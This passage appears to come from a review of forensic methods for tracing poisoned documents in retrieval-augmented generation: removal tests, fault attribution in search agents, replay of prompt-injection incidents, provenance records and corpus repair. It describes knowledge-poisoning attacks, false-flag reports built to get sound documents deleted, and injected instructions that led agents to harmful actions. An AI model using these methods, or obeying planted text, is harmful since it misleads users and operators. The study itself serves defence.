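The median deletion had no effect on the quality of the answer, the quality of the next query or the number of searches. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues class 36% of the documents as "bridge evidence". Such a document didn't help a model that read it alone, but deleting it made the run worse on a combined measure of all three effects.

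That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the combined measure counts an extra search as harm even if the answer is unaffected. Deleting a document improved the answer's F1 by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so large gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Some of them may have come from the search taking a different course after a small change, rather than from anything important in the deleted document. The runs used a temperature of zero, which doesn't remove this noise entirely, so regenerated runs need the same controls as single replays.

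### Finding the step where the error began

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, test whether an investigator can identify the step that caused a failure. They insert a known fault into one step of a run and let the agent continue. If the final answer is wrong, they apply several methods to find the faulty step.

In the larger experiment, the fault was a single changed fact in an otherwise relevant document, which made the document resemble a poisoned one. The agents used GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a similar dataset with longer chains of facts.

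Two of the methods are repair tests, which rerun a suspect step's original query against the clean documents and check whether the final answer becomes correct. Frozen repair keeps all the later steps as they were, while regeneration lets the agent redo them. Both start with the first step and stop as soon as a repair works. The researchers compare them with a judge model that reads the log, and with a coverage rule that picks the first step whose documents contain too little of the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of failures that each method assigned to the right step.

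| Method | Fault in step 1 (91 failures) | Fault in step 2 (51 failures) | Fault in step 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the log | 43 | 49 | 57 |
| Frozen repair | 88 | 59 | not tested |
| Regeneration | 92 | 14 | not tested |
| Coverage rule | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The coverage rule's perfect score for step 1 means little because, in the other experiment, it named step 1 in 96% of all failures, wherever the fault was. At step 2, the difference between frozen repair and the judge could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The repair tests allowed only two attempts, so they never reached step 3.

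The experiment's design probably explains most of regeneration's poor result at step 2 (14%). Pothuru and colleagues changed the fact only in the agent's log and left the corpus clean. When the test repairs step 1 and regenerates the rest, step 2 runs again on clean documents, so the fault disappears and the test attributes it to step 1. In one case, they changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second step of a search for a country's president. Regeneration pointed to step 1, frozen repair correctly pointed to step 2, and the judge pointed to step 3.

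In a poisoned corpus, by contrast, the poisoned document would still be there when the system searches again, so deleting a harmless document from step 1 would not clean up step 2. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to how well regeneration would trace poisoned documents. Pothuru and colleagues leave faults in the corpus to future work.

Frozen repair did worse in the other experiment, where the faults were empty, irrelevant, outdated or misleading search results. It found the right step in 51% of failures at step 1, 25% at step 2 and 48% at step 3. This is probably because, as in the singer example, later queries and documents can still carry the error after the investigator repairs the step where it began.

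The agents often recovered on their own. When a fact was changed in the first or second step, about 70% of answers were still correct, compared with 27% when it was changed in the third. Of the 527 runs with a changed fact, 177 failed, and only 60 of those produced an answer containing any of the changed text. In the other 117, the agent gave a different wrong answer or found no answer. RAGCharacter's rule for selecting events would exclude many of these cases, because it requires the answer to match text in the prompt.

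All these methods except simple inspection of the log need the correct answer, which an investigator may not have. In these tests, the judge also received the correct answer. The agents ran at their default temperatures, and no control reran the later steps with nothing changed, so some of the failures and repairs may be due to chance.

### Removing text from an agent's session

Some agents also act on what they read, for example by sending emails or deleting files. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild reported incidents offline and test whether removing the suspected cause prevents the harm. Most of the causes they study, such as excessive permissions, don't involve planted text, but their framework, ROGUE-AI, includes two kinds of replay that remove an input.

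One test for incidents involving injected instructions replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length in the same place and reruns the whole session. In 43 replications of incidents blamed on untrusted instructions, five current models caused harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

The second replay concerns a single decision. The researchers cut a harmful session just before the first harmful action and have the same model choose that action again five times. They then repeat this with one edit to the log, such as removing text written by someone other than the user. They count the edit as removing a cause only if:

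- the unchanged log leads to harm in at least three of the five repeats;
- the edit at least halves the rate of harm, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap;
- a neutral note of the same length in the same place doesn't have the same effect.

This is a strict test. With five repeats of each version, only a fall from five harmful actions to none satisfies the second condition.

Of 208 harmful sessions, removing an attacker's text passed the test in 13. In another 21, removing text by a third party who was not an attacker passed, so text whose removal stops the harm doesn't always come from an attacker. In 62 sessions, two or more edits each passed, so finding one successful removal doesn't rule out other causes.

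The replay also keeps everything before the harmful action fixed. If planted text misdirected the agent several steps earlier, removing it just before that action may change nothing, and the investigator would have to regenerate the session from the point where the agent first read the text.

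## From a successful removal test to a finding of poisoning

A removal test shows that a system stops giving an answer when certain documents are missing. To conclude that those documents are poisoned, an investigator has to accept four premises:

1. The reported answer was wrong.
2. The answer changed because the content of these documents was gone.
3. The error lies in the documents rather than in how the generator used them.
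4. Someone planted or altered the documents in order to change answers.

Replays can settle only the second. The others depend on facts about the world and about who supplied the text, and any can be false even when removing the document changed the answer.

### False reports

A removal test can also implicate a document that supports a correct answer. Suppose K is 3 and the ranking is b1, b2, p1, p2, where each b supports "Canberra" and each p supports "Sydney". The context holds b1, b2 and p1, so the system answers "Canberra" by two to one. An attacker reports that answer as wrong. Deleting b1 from the corpus brings p2 into the context and changes the answer to "Sydney", so the test implicates b1. If the operator then deletes b1 permanently, the system will answer "Sydney", as the attacker intended.

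Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack, and both traceback papers exclude it by assuming that the reported answers are wrong. Honest but inexact reports are less of a problem. When a language model reworded the reported answers, as a user might from memory, RAGOrigin's accuracy stayed at 98% or above.

Someone can check the log to see whether the system gave the reported answer or the answer was invented. If the system gave it, someone has to check the answer against a source outside the corpus. The human review that the RAGOrigin paper recommends should therefore cover the report as well as the flagged documents.

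### A second attacker's answer

Several attackers may want different answers to the same question, as rival parties might before an election. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks alone and then against each other in random groups. The success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG fell from 84% alone to 12% in competition, and that of the black-box version fell from 74% to 8%. The strongest attack, GASLITE, fell from 87% to 58%.

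The losing attackers' documents are still in the corpus. For white-box PoisonedRAG, the F1 score for retrieving planted documents fell from 0.98 to 0.18, so competitors had pushed most of them out of the context. The paper doesn't test removal, but deleting the winner's documents could let a losing attacker's documents move up and change the answer from one falsehood to another.

Such a flip can even make a clean document look poisoned. Suppose K is 5 and the ranking is x1, x2, y1, y2, b1, y3, where the x and y documents come from two attackers and b1 is clean. The generator gives the answer that the most retrieved documents support, and a tie goes to the answer with the highest-ranked supporting document, so the system gives x's answer. Deleting b1 from the corpus brings in y3 and changes the answer to y's, although b1 supported neither answer. Deleting b1 from the prompt alone doesn't change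 the answer, so the flip was caused by adding y3.

RAGOrigin's accuracy was at least 98% on questions that several attackers had poisoned with different answers, but the task was to find the documents behind the one answer a user had reported. So the operator still has to ask the question again after deleting those documents and treat another false answer as a new event.

### True documents that answer a different question

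*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which film officially won Best Picture. The system finds a page about the film first announced as the winner and names that film. Deleting the page would probably correct the answer, even though the page contains no error.

To measure this, they rewrote benchmark questions so that the answer changed, added documents that correctly answered the rewritten versions, and asked the original questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three search agents and four benchmarks. The largest fall was from 69.3% to 52.0%, in a setting where the agent gave the rewritten question's answer 27% of the time. In another setting, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, apparently because the added facts sometimes served as clues. Deleting such documents can therefore make other answers worse.

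An investigator can check for this by finding the question the document answers. If the document answers that question correctly, it may be better to change the system's instructions. Telling GPT-5 mini to check exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced the rate of neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%.

However, a planted document can still be accurate. The same paper suggests that a seller could publish accurate product pages that closely match what shoppers ask for but fail one of their requirements. Fact-checking would not flag those pages, even though the seller wrote them to change answers.

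### Honest mistakes and out-of-date documents

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies. It counts a failure only if the model answered correctly without retrieval and wrongly after reading one outdated document. Every such failure should pass a removal test even though there was no attack, because removing the document restores the correct answer.

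These failures were common. Outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, although neither model was told to trust the documents. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, also finds that retrieving only outdated passages does more harm than retrieving nothing relevant.

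RAGForensics would probably flag these documents as poisoned, because its judge ignores whether a text is true.

Data-entry errors can have the same effect. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) used a language model to write plausible errors into reference documents, imitating stale or mistyped records. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.6% of questions correctly with clean documents, 42.3% with no documents and 27% with documents containing factual errors. In the last test, the system retrieved only corrupted documents, whereas a neglected corpus would usually return a mixture of corrupted and clean ones.

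A document's text sometimes shows intent. An instruction to ignore all other documents is hard to explain innocently. A false statement alone could easily be an innocent error, which an old date or an earlier version of the page may explain.

An outdated document may also be worth keeping, since it correctly answers questions about the past. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old guidance and dated the question either before or after the guidance lapsed. The dates alone changed few answers. When the prompt also included the guidance's expiry date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Noting when a document expired may therefore work as well as deleting it, at least with large models.

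### When no removal changes the answer

If an investigator deletes every suspected document and still gets the reported answer, the generator may have learned the error in training. Both traceback papers propose a test for this.

The RAGForensics test is to delete the flagged documents and ask the question again. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for it. The RAGOrigin test is to ask the generator the question with no documents. If the generator gives the reported answer, the test attributes the error to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried this test on 100 errors per dataset that had occurred without an attack, and it correctly identified 97% of them.

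The paper doesn't report how often the test attributes a false answer to the model when an attack caused it. This error would occur whenever an attacker chose a false answer that the generator already tended to give, and such answers may be the easiest to induce.

The RAGForensics test can also miss a real attack if some of the poison is still in the corpus, as the Sydney example showed. It would have missed every refusal attack that still worked after RAGForensics's deletions.

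Running both tests gives more information than either one alone.

| Answer with no documents | Answer after deleting the suspects | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | The suspects helped to cause the reported answer |
| Different | As reported | Other documents are still causing it, so the search should continue |
| As reported | Different | The generator makes this mistake alone, but the remaining documents correct it once the suspects are gone |
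| As reported | As reported | The generator may be enough to cause the error, but documents may contribute too |

In the last case, the investigator can put a single correct document in the prompt. If that corrects the answer, and adding a suspect document brings the error back, the suspect document is harmful whatever the generator learned in training.

Neither test distinguishes an attack from an honest error in a document. The models in the outdated-document experiments answered correctly without retrieval, so both tests would point to the documents as the source of the wrong answers. An investigator who relied only on these tests could easily mistake an old guideline for an attack.

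### Evidence beyond the reported question

Investigators can distinguish the effect of a removal from chance variation by replaying the prompt repeatedly, both with the removal and unchanged as a control. Cui and Liu's system keeps a complete log of each run, so a second investigator can also repeat the tests.

Rewording the question shows whether the effect depends on one exact prompt. Poison often survives rewording. In the study of competing attacks, Chen and colleagues gave attackers five paraphrases of each question and tested the attacks on five others. Without competing attackers, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% of the time and the white-box version 87%. If removing a suspect document changes the answer for only one wording of the question, that change is weaker evidence that the document is poisoned.

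The investigator can also find other questions that retrieve the document and replay them with and without it. An ordinary page with one mistake will often help answer some of these questions. A document that affects only one answer, always in the same false direction, is more suspicious. But helping with other questions doesn't clear a document, because an attacker can add an accurate passage to a planted one, as RAGOrigin did in its evasion tests.

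None of this identifies an author. Several documents that support the same false answer and arrived on the same day from the same account are much stronger evidence of poisoning than any one of them alone. To find such a pattern, the operator needs records of where each document came from.

### Recording who supplied each passage

*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) describes a system that creates these records as passages enter the corpus. Each record contains the passage's web address, the party that supplied it, the time, the verdicts of any detectors, and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes). A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that nobody has altered the record.

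RAGtrap keeps two indexes, one from each passage's hash to its supplier and one from each supplier to all of its passages. Tracing a suspect passage to its supplier therefore takes a single lookup, about 79 microseconds in the paper's tests, and no calls to a language model. If the supplier is malicious or compromised, the operator can revoke it, which deletes everything it supplied and blocks later contributions.

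In a test on 500 poisoned passages, RAGtrap traced 99% to their source. It returned no result for the other five because a benign source had supplied identical text. The lookup also fails if the investigator's copy differs at all from the stored text, for example because a later stage reformatted it. When the researchers altered each suspect passage with a probability of 30%, RAGtrap traced 69% of them, and at a probability of 50%, it traced 50%. Logging the identifiers of retrieved passages avoids this problem because the investigator can then read the stored text.

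The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would identify real attackers. The dataset had no supplier records, so Kapelinski and Kreutz assigned the same attacker identity to every passage already labelled as poisoned. A real attacker could use many accounts or edit a page on a trusted site.

The RAGtrap paper states other limits. RAGtrap doesn't detect poisoning, so someone else has to find the suspect passage or source first. It has no record of text that entered the corpus by another route, and it relies on an honest operator whose signing key is safe. The signature certifies only where a passage came from, and a passage from a reputable source can still be false.

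Even so, supplier records are more direct evidence about the fourth premise than any replay. If every contribution from a new account supports the same false answer, the pattern is hard to explain as an honest mistake. If an account has years of sound contributions and one bad passage, its owner might have made an error, or someone might have broken into the account.

### Repairing the corpus

An operator often has to protect users before the investigation ends. The main repairs differ in what they leave behind and what they destroy.

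| Repair | Poison that may remain | Sound content lost | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a minimum set | Any planted document not needed for the flip | Little, but the set may contain a sound document instead of a planted one | None found |
| Delete every suspect | Whatever the tracing missed | Every document flagged by mistake | In the RAGForensics tests, 0% to 12% of attacks survived |
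| Quarantine every suspect | The same as for deletion | None permanently | None found |
| Revoke a source | Poison from other sources | Everything sound that the source supplied | No sound passages lost, in a test where the source supplied only poison |
| Add correct documents | All of it | None | 96% to 100% of answers correct when combined with deletion |

How many clean documents are lost by deleting every suspect depends on the tracing method and the model behind it. Kapelinski and Kreutz ran RAGForensics and RAGOrigin with a small open model on 1,000 passages, half of them clean. RAGForensics wrongly flagged 13% of the clean passages, far more than in its developers' tests, and RAGOrigin flagged 1%. Both methods were given a fixed list of ten passages per question, so the experiment did not test how well they search the corpus. *CleanBase* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious documents,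 notes that such losses may hardly matter if other documents contain the same information. They matter more when the deleted document is the only one on its subject.

Quarantine keeps a document in storage but excludes it from retrieval. It protects users as well as deletion does, and the operator can restore the document if it proves to be true or merely out of date. Quarantine is therefore safer than deletion while any of the four premises is in doubt. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend it for passages that look suspicious on arrival, although their prototype only records the warnings.

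Revoking a source can avoid the damage from deleting whole documents. The same researchers built 206 documents that mixed sound passages with planted ones. With three planted passages in each, deleting the documents removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 (52%) were sound. With one planted passage in each, 77% were sound. In the three-passage case, revoking the attacker's identity removed only the 618 planted passages, because that identity had supplied nothing else. Revoking a hacked website or a compromised wiki editor would also remove genuine content.

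Deletion often leaves the user without a correct answer, so the RAGForensics paper proposes adding one. The operator determines the correct answer, and a language model turns it into a statement of at most 30 words. The operator puts the statement inside tags that mark it as the latest information, and a new system prompt includes an instruction to prefer tagged text. The system also stores the user's question as a search key, so similar questions retrieve the statement.

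With deletion alone, between 40% and 84% of answers were correct. Adding the statements after deletion raised this to between 96% and 100%, and the attacker's answer never appeared. Zhang and colleagues propose the method mainly for errors that come from the model itself, but these tests used poisoned questions and always added the statements after deleting the suspect documents.

Used alone, the method would hide the poison for one question, but the poison could still affect others. An attacker who learned the tags could also use them in planted text. If the fact later changes, the tagged statement will override newer documents, so the operator needs to record when to review the statement.
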